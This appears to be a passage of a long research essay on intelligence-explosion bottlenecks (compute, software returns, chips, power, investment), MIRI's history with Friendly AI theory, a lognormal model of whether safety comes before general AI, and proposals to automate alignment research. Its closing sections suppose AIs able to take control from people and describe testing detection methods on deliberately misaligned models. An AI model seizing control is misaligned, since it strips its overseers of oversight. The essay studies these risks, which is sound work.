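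The argument that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs is more important because, if it is correct, an input that was assumed to be fixed can grow. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments, those close in size to the largest training runs, matter. Better algorithms don't increase the number of these, since a company uses the same improvement to train a larger model. Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's total AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments each year, yet algorithms kept improving at a similar rate.

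This is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck, though it would be stronger if nothing else had changed. Leading companies have been doubling or tripling their staff each year, and some of the progress may have come from the growth of the models itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others that found algorithmic improvements saved proportionally more compute on large models than on small ones.

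In an extreme version of this effect, a new algorithm brings no benefit until models are large enough to use it. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with the equation C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T stays at 1,000, raising A from 100 to 1,000 makes C ten times as large, but raising A further does nothing. Automated researchers could produce a large jump in capability and then have to wait for more chips. But companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building large models. If chips became scarce, AI researchers could look for improvements that work at a fixed model size.

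Davidson puts the elasticity at roughly 0.83 to 1. With equal weights, limited compute would hardly slow an explosion at first but could slow it a great deal once the research workforce had grown by several orders of magnitude. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year. If compute had two-thirds of the weight, the low end of his elasticity range would cap progress at 7.6 times the present pace, making such a rise much harder.

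### The returns to software research

Even with plenty of compute, an explosion would fail if new ideas became too hard to find. Davidson and Daniel Eth use r for the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. This r is the ratio λ/β described earlier, not Ord's exponent. Progress accelerates when r is above 1.

Epoch AI's data on computer vision suggest a value of about 1.4. Davidson adjusts this in both directions and reaches a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, a value of 1.2 means that each doubling of software efficiency takes 11 per cent less time than the one before. At 3.6, each doubling takes 39 per cent less time. At 0.4, each takes 2.8 times as long as the one before, and the explosion soon dies out.

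Davidson and Houlden used such estimates to make a forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They give about a 60 per cent chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. Even the smaller speed-up would be a considerable shock.

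These probabilities rest on little data. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) found suggestive evidence of increasing returns but considered it highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models may be wrong. A company could measure the trade-off between labour and compute directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. Cunningham and colleagues say this would be expensive and suggest using AI systems in place of extra staff or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

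### Whether AI already speeds up its own progress enough

Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether AI progress had become self-sustaining by 2026, meaning that it would accelerate even if companies added no more people or chips. Their test multiplies three numbers and asks whether the product exceeds 1:

1. The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
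2. The response of capability to efficiency comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI. A tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points, or 6.5 points for each factor of e (about 2.72).
3. The response of research effort to capability is the share by which one more index point increases the amount of research done. Nobody has measured it well.

The product exceeds 1 only if the third number is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more index point would have to raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

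To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point has been rising.

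The threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve, and Cunningham and colleagues collected widely differing estimates of that rate. The last column of the table shows the threshold their formula gives for each estimate, with the other numbers unchanged.

| What the estimate covers | Improvement per year | Years to improve 1,000-fold | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training stage, small models | 1.5-fold | 17 | 42% |
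| Main training stage, largest models | 2.5-fold | 7.5 | 18% |
| Main training stage, earlier estimate (2024) | 3-fold | 6.3 | 15% |
| All stages (2025) | 3.5-fold | 5.5 | 13% |
| All stages (2026) | 10-fold | 3 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9 per cent per point would be enough to make AI progress self-sustaining. The conclusion that it is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends on a number that researchers know only to within a factor of several. But if engineers are only twice as productive, the gain is about 4 per cent per point, which is too little in every row. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold now that companies use so much AI, which would raise every threshold.

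Most of the evidence on how much AI contributes to AI research comes from companies that sell AI. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reported that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for its models from 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. These figures show that the companies use AI heavily, but lines of code measure activity rather than progress, and OpenAI's 100-fold increase may have started from a very small share.

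Independent organisations have less evidence. A 2026 METR survey also relied on self-reports, with technical workers estimating that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. An earlier METR study measured the effect directly and found that the AI tools of early 2025 made experienced software developers less productive. Those tools are now out of date, but the result is a reason to be careful with people's own estimates.

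In September 2026, an Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led it. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The two results are compatible, because if a quarter of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about a third faster. Automation greatly speeds up research only when little slow work remains, whether that is making human decisions or waiting for experiments.

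Cunningham and colleagues describe a related way for progress to stall. Suppose AI can improve only one of two parts of a model's training. If each part takes half the compute, making that one infinitely efficient only doubles the efficiency of the whole. They expect such "growth spurts" because AI is better at problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as making existing programs run faster, than at choosing a new design for a model. Spillovers could still prolong a spurt, for example if an AI optimising for a narrow test discovered a much better way to learn.

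### Chips, memory, power and money

A company that runs short of compute can buy more. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Even if research were limited entirely by the compute available for near-frontier experiments, research effort could still grow at the same rate, provided that the experiments stayed the same size. The bottleneck would then prevent a sudden acceleration but not continued rapid progress.

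Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, concluded that training runs of about 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. By the rough estimate given earlier, GPT-6 Astra used between 6×10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. If Epoch AI's estimate of about 2×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 is right, OpenAI's largest runs have grown 2.6- to 3.1-fold a year since early 2023. They would have to grow 3.5- to 3.9-fold a year to reach 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030.

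OpenAI is therefore somewhat behind the pace needed to meet the forecast, though the comparison uses only one company's models and an uncertain figure for Astra. If OpenAI's training runs keep growing at their recent rate, its largest run at the end of 2030 would use between 4×10^28 and 1.2×10^29 FLOP. That would fall short of the forecast by less than a factor of ten and still be at least 60 times as large as Astra's run.

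Epoch AI expected memory and packaging to limit the number of chips more than processor production would. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. In packaging, another factory mounts these stacks beside the processor with very fine connections. A shortage at either stage leaves some processors unusable, and building more capacity takes years. An AI that designed a better processor would still have to wait for that capacity to be built.

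Power limits where companies can put the chips. Astra's 100,000 chips would draw about 290 megawatts, using the figures for racks and cooling given earlier. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP on the same chips in the same time would need 58 to 97 gigawatts. With chips four times as efficient and twice the time, the run would need 7 to 12 gigawatts. This is at most about a third of one per cent of the world's electricity, but a very large amount for one place.

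Epoch AI expected the largest single sites to draw between 1 and 5 gigawatts by 2030, so a run of that size would probably have to use several sites at once. Its September 2026 ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, listed Colossus 2 as the largest site in operation, at about 946 megawatts. That was already close to the bottom of the range forecast for 2030, though reaching the top would require a fivefold increase.

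Local opposition makes such sites harder to build. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that opponents stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had cancelled projects worth $85 billion over three years. That is small compared with the $725 billion that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon alone planned to invest in 2026, which was 77 per cent more than in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*).

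Spending can't keep growing at that rate for very long. Four more years of 77 per cent growth would bring the four companies' investment to about $7 trillion in 2030, roughly 6 per cent of the world's present annual output. Not all of this money goes to AI, but AI accounts for most of the increase. Growth of 77 per cent, or 1.77-fold, is also slower than the 2.5-fold yearly increase in hardware spending that Genewein and colleagues assumed. Using the lower figure reduces their estimate of yearly growth in effective compute from about 11-fold to 8-fold.

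Money could also run short before chips or power do. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but that investors still finance most of their spending, so growth in compute would slow if investors lost confidence. Alternatively, more capable AI could earn enough to pay for more chips, which would be used to produce still more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to be slower than the software loop because it includes construction. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* goes further, forecasting an "industrial explosion" in which AI speeds up the expansion of industry. Chips and power would then be scarce only until automated factories and construction caught up with demand, unless governments capped compute.

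### Dettmers and Fu on whether chips can still improve

More efficient chips would ease the shortage of both power and money. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that hardware has almost stopped improving. His earlier research showed how to run AI models with less precise numbers, which is one of the main ways chips have become faster at AI.

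A chip has to bring information together before it can calculate with it, and he argues that the resources needed to move it rise with the square of the distance. Smaller transistors make calculation more efficient but help much less with movement, so memory takes up an increasing share of the chip. Engineers could easily build a processor with far more arithmetic units, but the memory couldn't supply them with data.

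He says performance per dollar peaked around 2018. The gains since then came from features that engineers can add only once, including special circuits for multiplying matrices, high-bandwidth memory, and number formats that shrank from 16 bits to 8 and then 4. He expects improvements in connecting chips within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

Dettmers adds to this a general claim that linear progress needs exponential resources. He argues that for years, chips improved exponentially and offset the growing resources that better models needed. Without those improvements, each equal step in AI takes several times the resources of the last. He expected scaling to last one or two more years. In his view, a superintelligent AI would face the same resource demands, so it could fill gaps in what technology can do but could not set off a runaway process. He also thinks that the transformer, the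 design behind today's language models, is close to the physical optimum.

Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises a reply by Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on the low-level programs that run AI on chips. Fu argues that developers waste most of the capacity of the hardware they already have. Leading training runs often achieve only about 20 per cent of the chips' rated speed, and systems that answer users' requests often achieve less than 10 per cent. He adds that the models of the time lagged behind the available hardware, because companies had trained them on older chips and had not yet made full use of clusters with more than 100,000 new ones.

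Fu and Dettmers disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Raising use of the chips from 20 to 100 per cent would give a fivefold gain, and moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers might double that. Together these would give a tenfold gain, about what Fu promises, though in practice nobody reaches 100 per cent. This is another gain that engineers can make only once, so it postpones the limit Dettmers describes without removing it.

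Dettmers's stronger claims are harder to defend. Epoch AI estimates that the present approach to making chips could still improve energy efficiency about 200-fold, and the Landauer limit is several orders of magnitude beyond that. He offers no calculation showing that the transformer is near a physical optimum. Even if chips never became cheaper, effective compute would grow about fivefold a year if spending rose 77 per cent a year and algorithms improved threefold a year, for as long as the growth in spending lasted.

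His own examples also suggest that progress can come from software. He notes that the small Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai came close to the best models without enormous resources. They may have done so partly by copying what the leaders had discovered at great expense. But if they found the improvements themselves, good ideas can replace a lot of compute, as a software explosion requires.

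The 16-point gain between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 shows that AI had not reached a plateau by mid-2026. This doesn't refute Dettmers, because companies paid for the progress with the rapidly rising investment that he considers unsustainable. Progress after spending levels off will be a better test of his view.

Part of the disagreement is about the definition of AGI. Dettmers counts a system as AGI only if it can also do economically useful physical work, and he doubts that robots will manage this cheaply. General AI, as defined here, needs to do only intellectual work, so his argument about robots doesn't apply to it. Dettmers himself urged people to use AI agents or be left behind, in a debate on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). In the same debate, Fu said that agents could already help write the low-level programs that determine how much of a chip's speed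 a company can use. If he is right, AI has begun to ease the compute shortage, though a chip running at 20 per cent of its rated speed can become at most five times as fast this way.

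## The plan to finish Friendly AI theory before general AI

Scarce chips and slow experiments may delay an intelligence explosion, but none of the limits examined so far makes general AI impossible. Its safety may therefore depend on whether its builders already know how to give it good goals. The Singularity Institute worked for years to develop a theory of how to do this before anyone built general AI. By 2024, it thought the theory was very unlikely to be ready in time.

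### The 2015 deadline

Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, the engineering of matter on the scale of molecules, to produce weapons that could kill everyone. His first aim was for a mind more intelligent than any human to exist before then. In a message quoted in den Otter's *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999), he gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of survival. He thought the most realistic dates were before 2015 for a war fought with nanotechnology and 2020 for an AI able to improve itself. By those estimates, AI would arrive at least five years too late unless someone sped up its development.

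Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, therefore set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005. He thought these dates were the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies, not the most likely dates for AI. He planned to release an open-source AI that helped programmers write software. Companies would adopt it to save money, and their improvements would speed up the project. After he and two colleagues founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he marked much of the plan as obsolete because he now thought a small private team might be enough.

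Neither the war nor the self-improving AI came by the date he had given. His mistake about nanotechnology was more serious, because that threat was his reason for rushing to build AI.

MIRI, as the institute was later named, says its founders at first wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to reject this assumption, and around 2003 the institute turned to making AI safe. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the institute's official mission from 2000 to 2006 as creating a Friendly, self-improving AI.

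Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) dates his change of mind to late 2002, when he realised that his 1997 AI proposals would have been lethal if anyone had carried them out. Until then he had answered calls for caution by saying that careless rivals would build AI first. He now thought that a project that doesn't know how to make its AI safe can kill everyone, even if all its rivals are worse. He resolved not to go ahead until he knew that doing so was safe.

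One commenter, apparently Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, thought this strategy was risky. He expected that anyone who worked on Friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things, and that the theory would take longer to develop than the first powerful AI. Another reader replied that there is no point in being first with a system that does harm. If both were right, the strategy could succeed only if nobody else built general AI before the theory was finished.

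### Turning philosophy into mathematics

For several years the institute mostly wrote about the problem and built a community around it. In 2013 it changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and made mathematical research its main work. Muehlhauser told supporters in *Greetings from The Executive Director* that this had been the goal for about ten years.

MIRI (2013) divided the open problems of Friendly AI into mathematics problems, which had already been stated precisely, and philosophy problems, such as how to work out what humans value, which were too confusing for anyone to state precisely. MIRI hoped that researchers would gradually turn all the philosophy problems into mathematics, as Claude Shannon had done with the idea of information.

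MIRI's main example of a mathematical problem was the "Löbian obstacle". Suppose an AI replaces itself with an improved version only if it can prove that the new version will act well. The new version will also act on proofs, so the old version must prove that whatever its successor proves is true. Löb's theorem makes this difficult. If a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. A system that could prove this for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. An AI can still trust a successor that uses a weaker logic, but each generation can then prove less than the one before.

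A four-person workshop in November 2012 had made progress on a related problem. Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define which of its own sentences are true. The participants got around this limit with a logic that can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, provided that it never treats them as exactly known. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, commented on a draft within hours.

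That reaction was one of MIRI's reasons for preferring mathematics. A mathematician can find a well-stated problem interesting without sharing any of MIRI's views about AI, and good philosophical work was hard to buy. These are sensible reasons for a small organisation to choose the problems that are easiest to hand out, but they don't show that solving those problems would complete the theory. MIRI counted the extrapolation of human values among the problems nobody could yet state.

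Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a discussion of the plan with three sceptics: Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Yudkowsky described the mission as "just go do it", because civilisation didn't seem to be handling the problem. He had little hope of approaching an AI project thirty years later, just before it destroyed the world, with results that would make its system safe. He thought the builders would have to design for safety from the start. Muehlhauser agreed, although he thought the fastest route to general AI was probably a messy combination of machine-learning programs, a very different design.

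Amodei asked whether a Friendly AI could include a vision system that had learned from data. Yudkowsky was basically happy with that if people understood the learning algorithm and the system only formed beliefs about the world. He worried about learned parts that choose actions, and most of all about parts that decide how the AI changes itself, because an error there could permanently alter its goals.

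It is unclear whether MIRI meant to build the AI itself. Muehlhauser wrote at the time that he doubted the most likely route to success involved MIRI building most of it. In 2025, Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* described MIRI's plan around 2013 as building a world-altering Friendly AI. Some commenters replied that MIRI had mainly tried to solve the technical problem and build up a research field, while others cited old statements by Yudkowsky that support Dai's account.

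### Why MIRI gave up on finishing in time

MIRI began a more engineering-based research programme in 2017. Three years later Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, wrote that the programme had "largely failed". In January 2024 MIRI said the whole field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. By December, MIRI (2024) was putting its effort into persuading governments to suspend the most advanced AI research.

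MIRI gave two main reasons for its pessimism. It thought researchers understood far less than they would need to, and that most of them either worked on side issues or relied on assumptions that avoided the central difficulties. Some of its staff were also more impressed than they had expected by the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which made it more plausible that dangerous AI would need few further discoveries.

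A commenter on the January statement thought that researchers might still solve the technical problem within ten years. By the commenter's count, only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach, and many of them shared the same background assumptions. The commenter compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether, the medium that light supposedly travelled through, before Einstein did without it. The small number of attempts is a good reason not to treat MIRI's failure as proof that the problem is hopeless. The comparison with Einstein is a weaker argument, because it uses an example of a problem that somebody did solve.

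Dai argues that the plan was bad even given what people knew in 2013. It relied on untested philosophy, would have given a small group enormous power that most of the world would not have entrusted to it, and encouraged others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race. One commenter answered that any project to build superintelligent AI would share most of these faults, so they count against MIRI's plan only if there was a better alternative. The same commenter doubted that DeepMind's founders ever saw MIRI as a competitor, and thought that MIRI's public warnings drew more attention to the technology than its research did.

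### Whether safety research is harder to divide

In 2013 Yudkowsky asked whether slower economic growth would improve the chances of Friendly AI. He thought it would, for the following reasons:

1. The long-term future depends mainly on whether Friendly or unfriendly AI comes first.
2. Friendly AI needs a theory of how a system can keep its goals while it improves itself. Each insight builds on earlier ones, so the work has to happen largely in sequence.
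3. Builders of unfriendly AI can combine many separately developed pieces and rely more on raw computing power.
4. Economic growth pays for more researchers and computers, which helps the work that many people can do at once more than the work that has to be done in sequence.

The parameter λ in the research equation given earlier describes the same effect. Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.8 for general AI and 0.3 for safety. Doubling the number of researchers in both fields makes general AI research 1.74 times as fast but safety research only 1.23 times as fast. If general AI was 20 years away and safety theory 30, they are now 11.5 and 24.4 years away. Safety theory now needs more than twice as long as general AI, up from one and a half times as long.

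Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked on the probabilistic logic, thought the argument depended on too many claims. He listed five and gave each at most a 50 per cent chance. Yudkowsky replied with his own odds.

| Claim | Yudkowsky's odds | As a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly or unfriendly AI is what matters most for the future | 5:1 to 10:1 | 83–91% |
| This will happen soon, and relevant work has begun | none, as he thought it irrelevant | – |
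| The outcome depends on a theory of stable goals, and the main difficulty is that its steps must come in sequence | 2:1 to 4:1 | 67–80% |
| Growth now has a noticeable effect on AI work | 10:1 or better | at least 91% |

The third row combines two of Christiano's claims. Multiplying Yudkowsky's probabilities, with 10:1 odds for the last claim, gives a 51 to 66 per cent chance that all five claims are true. Christiano put that chance below 1 per cent. He estimated that raising productivity by 1 per cent for a year would make the future about 0.00002 per cent worse through this effect, and thought that the reduced risk of war would outweigh this harm many times over.

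Yudkowsky objected that one can make almost any event look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. Someone could have listed many requirements for a Moon landing, some of them unnecessary, and made the landing look impossible by multiplying their probabilities. Christiano replied that the argument did describe one specific chain of causes, while growth could affect the future in many other ways. He thought growth speeds up most of what people are trying to achieve, but speeds up accidents, wars and natural disasters less or not at all. It should therefore do good on balance, as long as people mostly try to do good things.

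Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed mainly over whether anything besides the race between safety and AI would matter much in the long run. Yudkowsky asked which benefits of growth would save the world faster than computer science destroyed it. Christiano thought war, terrorism and poor decisions could make AI go badly.

The researcher Katja Grace accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but thought economic growth would give safety researchers more time rather than less. If the economy grows and the population does not, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have done in parallel, and newcomers have to start from ignorance less often. The argument is convincing for chores and slow tools, but it also requires growth to make thinking more productive, since thinking is what takes the time in Yudkowsky's account. Grace acknowledged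 that growth might speed up other things without speeding up thought, though she did not find this obvious.

Dai inclined towards Yudkowsky's conclusion for a different reason. Suppose unfriendly AI requires 1,000 units of work and gets 10 a year, while Friendly AI requires 2,000 and gets one. Without growth, unfriendly AI arrives after 100 years. If both efforts grow by 5 per cent a year, it arrives after about 35. In both cases, only 100 of the 2,000 units for Friendly AI are done by then, so growth does not change which is finished first, but it shortens the time in which people might notice the danger and move resources to safety. After reading the other replies, Dai said he should perhaps be less certain.

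The whole debate was about general economic growth, but the share of the economy that goes to AI has mattered more. The big technology companies planned to increase investment by 77 per cent in 2026, far faster than the world economy is growing.

### What large trained models change

Yudkowsky's claims about capability research have held up fairly well. Companies have improved AI largely by adding chips, data and staff, and Muehlhauser's guess about a messy combination of machine-learning programs was close to what happened. The work can't all be done in parallel, though, because of the long training runs and sequential experiments described earlier.

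His claim about safety research is harder to judge because the research has changed. Developers train a large language model by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves as they want, rather than by writing down its goals, and nobody can yet read its goals from those numbers. Theorems about an AI that replaces itself only after a proof don't apply directly to such a system. If safety requires a complete theory, trained models have added a step, because researchers must either learn to understand these networks or replace them with something they understand. Yudkowsky said in 2013 that Friendly AI theory probably couldn't be added to a large existing AI.

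But trained models also let safety researchers run experiments. Many teams can look for different faults in the same model at once, so this work is much easier to divide than the search for a single theory. It can bring the safety date closer only if the results apply to much more capable systems, and MIRI thinks most current work misses the core difficulties. AI can now also do some of the kind of research that Yudkowsky thought people would have to do slowly. A system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might speed up a series of mathematical insights, once someone has stated the problem precisely.

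### A simple model of the race

The following model shows how the chance of finishing Friendly AI theory before general AI depends on when each is completed. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any forecast.

This example treats the waits until the AI date and the safety date as independent and lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of each wait follows a bell curve. The median wait is 20 years for general AI and 30 for safety, with log standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8. General AI then has about a two-thirds chance of taking between 11 and 36 years, and safety has about the same chance of taking between 13 and 67.

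Safety comes first if the logarithm of its wait is smaller than the logarithm of the wait for general AI. The first logarithm minus the second has a mean of ln(30/20), or 0.405, and a standard deviation of √(0.6² + 0.8²), or 1. The chance that this difference is below zero is about 34 per cent, even though safety's median is ten years later, because both dates are so uncertain.

In reality the dates are probably correlated. More computing power, more talented researchers or better AI tools would speed up both fields, and a war or depression could slow both down. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the difference becomes √(1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8), or 0.48, and the chance that safety is finished first falls to about 20 per cent. The chance falls because safety has the later median date, and it is less likely to overtake general AI when the same events affect both. If safety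 had the earlier median, correlation would raise its chance.

| Median wait for AI / safety | Safety first, independent | Safety first, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 30 years | 14% | 1% |
| 20 / 30 years | 34% | 20% |
| 30 / 30 years | 50% | 50% |
| 40 / 30 years | 61% | 72% |

The probabilities in this model depend only on the ratio of the medians, so halving both waits, as in Dai's example, leaves them unchanged. Growth lowers the chance of safety coming first only if it speeds up the two fields by different factors. With the illustrative values of λ used above, doubling the number of researchers in both fields lowers that chance from 34 to 23 per cent if the dates are independent.

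The model also assumes that safety theory will arrive eventually. If there were a 20 per cent chance that it never does, the 34 per cent result would fall to 27 per cent. The competitors in the model also make no decisions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models rival teams that can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions, so the date AI arrives depends partly on how much each team fears losing.

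### Forecasts of the two dates

Forecasts of general AI differ by decades, partly because they use different definitions. MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, and their median forecast was 9 years away, or about 2032. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, has separate questions on "weakly general" AI and on the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and people with outstanding forecasting records ("superforecasters") in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

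| Forecasters | What has to arrive | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI researchers, 2023 | AGI, as a Metaculus question defined it | about 2032 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | one system that passes a set of mostly academic and conversational tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | a system that also passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Experts, 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 |
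| Superforecasters, 2026 | the same | 2047 |

The last two dates are conditional on such an AI arriving before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80 per cent, so a conditional median of 2050 implies only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The institute said that recent test results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. The institute's definition is closer to general AI as used here than either Metaculus question is, but it is more demanding because it requires more than ordinary professional skill.

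In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the forecasting group AI Futures estimated that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. At that rate, seven more doublings would bring it to about 2,000 hours, a year of full-time work, in the second half of 2028. This extrapolates a trend and does not give a date for general AI, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

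Forecasts of the safety date are much rarer. In July 2023 OpenAI set itself a target of four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI, mainly by automating the research, but it disbanded the team working on this in May 2024. The commenter on MIRI's statement thought a solution within ten years was possible, without saying how likely. In 2013 Yudkowsky suggested offhand that it might take another 50 years of research to get useful work safely out of an AI that had learned by trial and error how to modify itself. None of these is a median forecast. Yudkowsky and colleagues declined to forecast even the AI date.

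Any estimate of whether safety will come before general AI therefore combines a disputed date for AI with a nearly unknown one for safety. If the two dates are independent and the safety median stays at an assumed 30 years, safety has a 5 per cent chance of coming first with an AI median of six years (Metaculus's later date) and a 41 per cent chance with an AI median of 24 years (the experts' conditional date).

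### What would count as "solved"

One objection to the model is that it assumes a single completion date for safety theory, even though the amount of work required depends on what people build and how sure they want to be that it is safe.

Steinhardt made part of this objection in 2013, arguing that the more technical safety work is done, the later in an AI's design developers can add safety. Developers who build it in from the beginning need less theory, but someone has to persuade them to do so. The same theory could therefore be enough for a cooperative developer with a simple design but useless to a company that has already trained a different type of system.

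How much confidence is necessary is also a matter of judgement. Yudkowsky thought that a team with a real Friendly AI design could become far more than 90 per cent confident in it, because anyone who understood the system well enough to reach 90 per cent could go further with extra effort. He did not believe that statistical tests alone could justify even 90 per cent confidence. A thousand successful trials are good evidence about the next one if conditions stay the same, but a superintelligent AI would act in conditions that no earlier test had included. Muehlhauser compared the task to preparing a Mars probe, where engineers test some parts, prove properties of others and add backups, though he thought a superintelligent AI would need much more work.

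A less ambitious goal would bring the safety date forward. One participant in the 2025 discussion recalled that around 2016 MIRI stopped aiming for an AI that would carry out humanity's considered wishes and began aiming for a limited system that would do scientific and engineering work to stabilise the world, leaving the full problem for later. Like the "shield AI" proposed in 2010, such a system might need much less theory than a fully Friendly AI.

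Researchers might also wrongly think they had finished the theory. Dai calls a safety problem "illegible" if it is hard to notice or to explain to the people who decide whether to switch an AI on. He argues that a small team could never justifiably be confident that it had found all such problems. If so, only a reckless team would launch its AI. This is a strong objection to relying on one group's judgement. It is weaker against a theory that many independent researchers have tried to break, though they could all miss the same problem.

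These points mean that the safety date depends on the particular system and the standard of confidence, but the date is still meaningful. For any proposed AI, one can ask whether its builders have good enough reason to expect it to be safe when they switch it on. They will have to answer that question again for each more capable system. If safety work had an independent 80 per cent chance of being ready in time at each of three stages, its chance of being ready at all three would be only about 51 per cent.

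The AI's builders would also have to use the completed theory. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that good intentions make no difference while nobody comprehensively understands how an AI works. Even if one group had that understanding, a different group might build the AI. If the group that built it first had a 70 per cent chance of knowing the theory and applying it correctly, the 34 per cent in the example would fall to 24 per cent.

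## Having AI systems do the safety research

If people can't finish safety theory before general AI arrives, AI systems might finish it. The proposal is to build AI that is good enough to do research but not yet dangerous, and to give it most of the alignment work. Supporters accept that making a superintelligent AI safe could take an enormous amount of work, but they hope many copies of a capable program, working at machine speed, could do it in time.

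Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sets out the reasoning in detail. His goal is an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

1. Such a researcher is no harder to build than a safe superintelligent AI.
2. If people could build a safe superintelligent AI by themselves, they could therefore build the researcher too.
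3. They might also manage to build the researcher even if the full problem is beyond them.
4. Many copies of the researcher could then do much of the remaining work far faster than people.

Carlsmith adds that people already assume capability research will take this route. Few expect humans to design a superintelligent AI directly, without AI systems first taking over more and more of the work.

The plan needs a period in which AI can do the research but can't yet take control from people. Carlsmith expects one, because an AI able to take control would probably also be able to do alignment research at the level of top experts. If so, the research ability will arrive no later than the ability to take control, but the period could still be short, and people might not be able to trust the AI's work during it.

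### OpenAI's Superalignment project

OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023, when it set a four-year target for aligning superintelligent AI. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team would first build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work.

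To make the first such researcher trustworthy, the team planned to use AI to help judge work that people find hard to judge. The team would then search the trained model automatically for bad behaviour and worrying internal features. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI would consider the problem solved only if the evidence convinced other machine learning and safety researchers.

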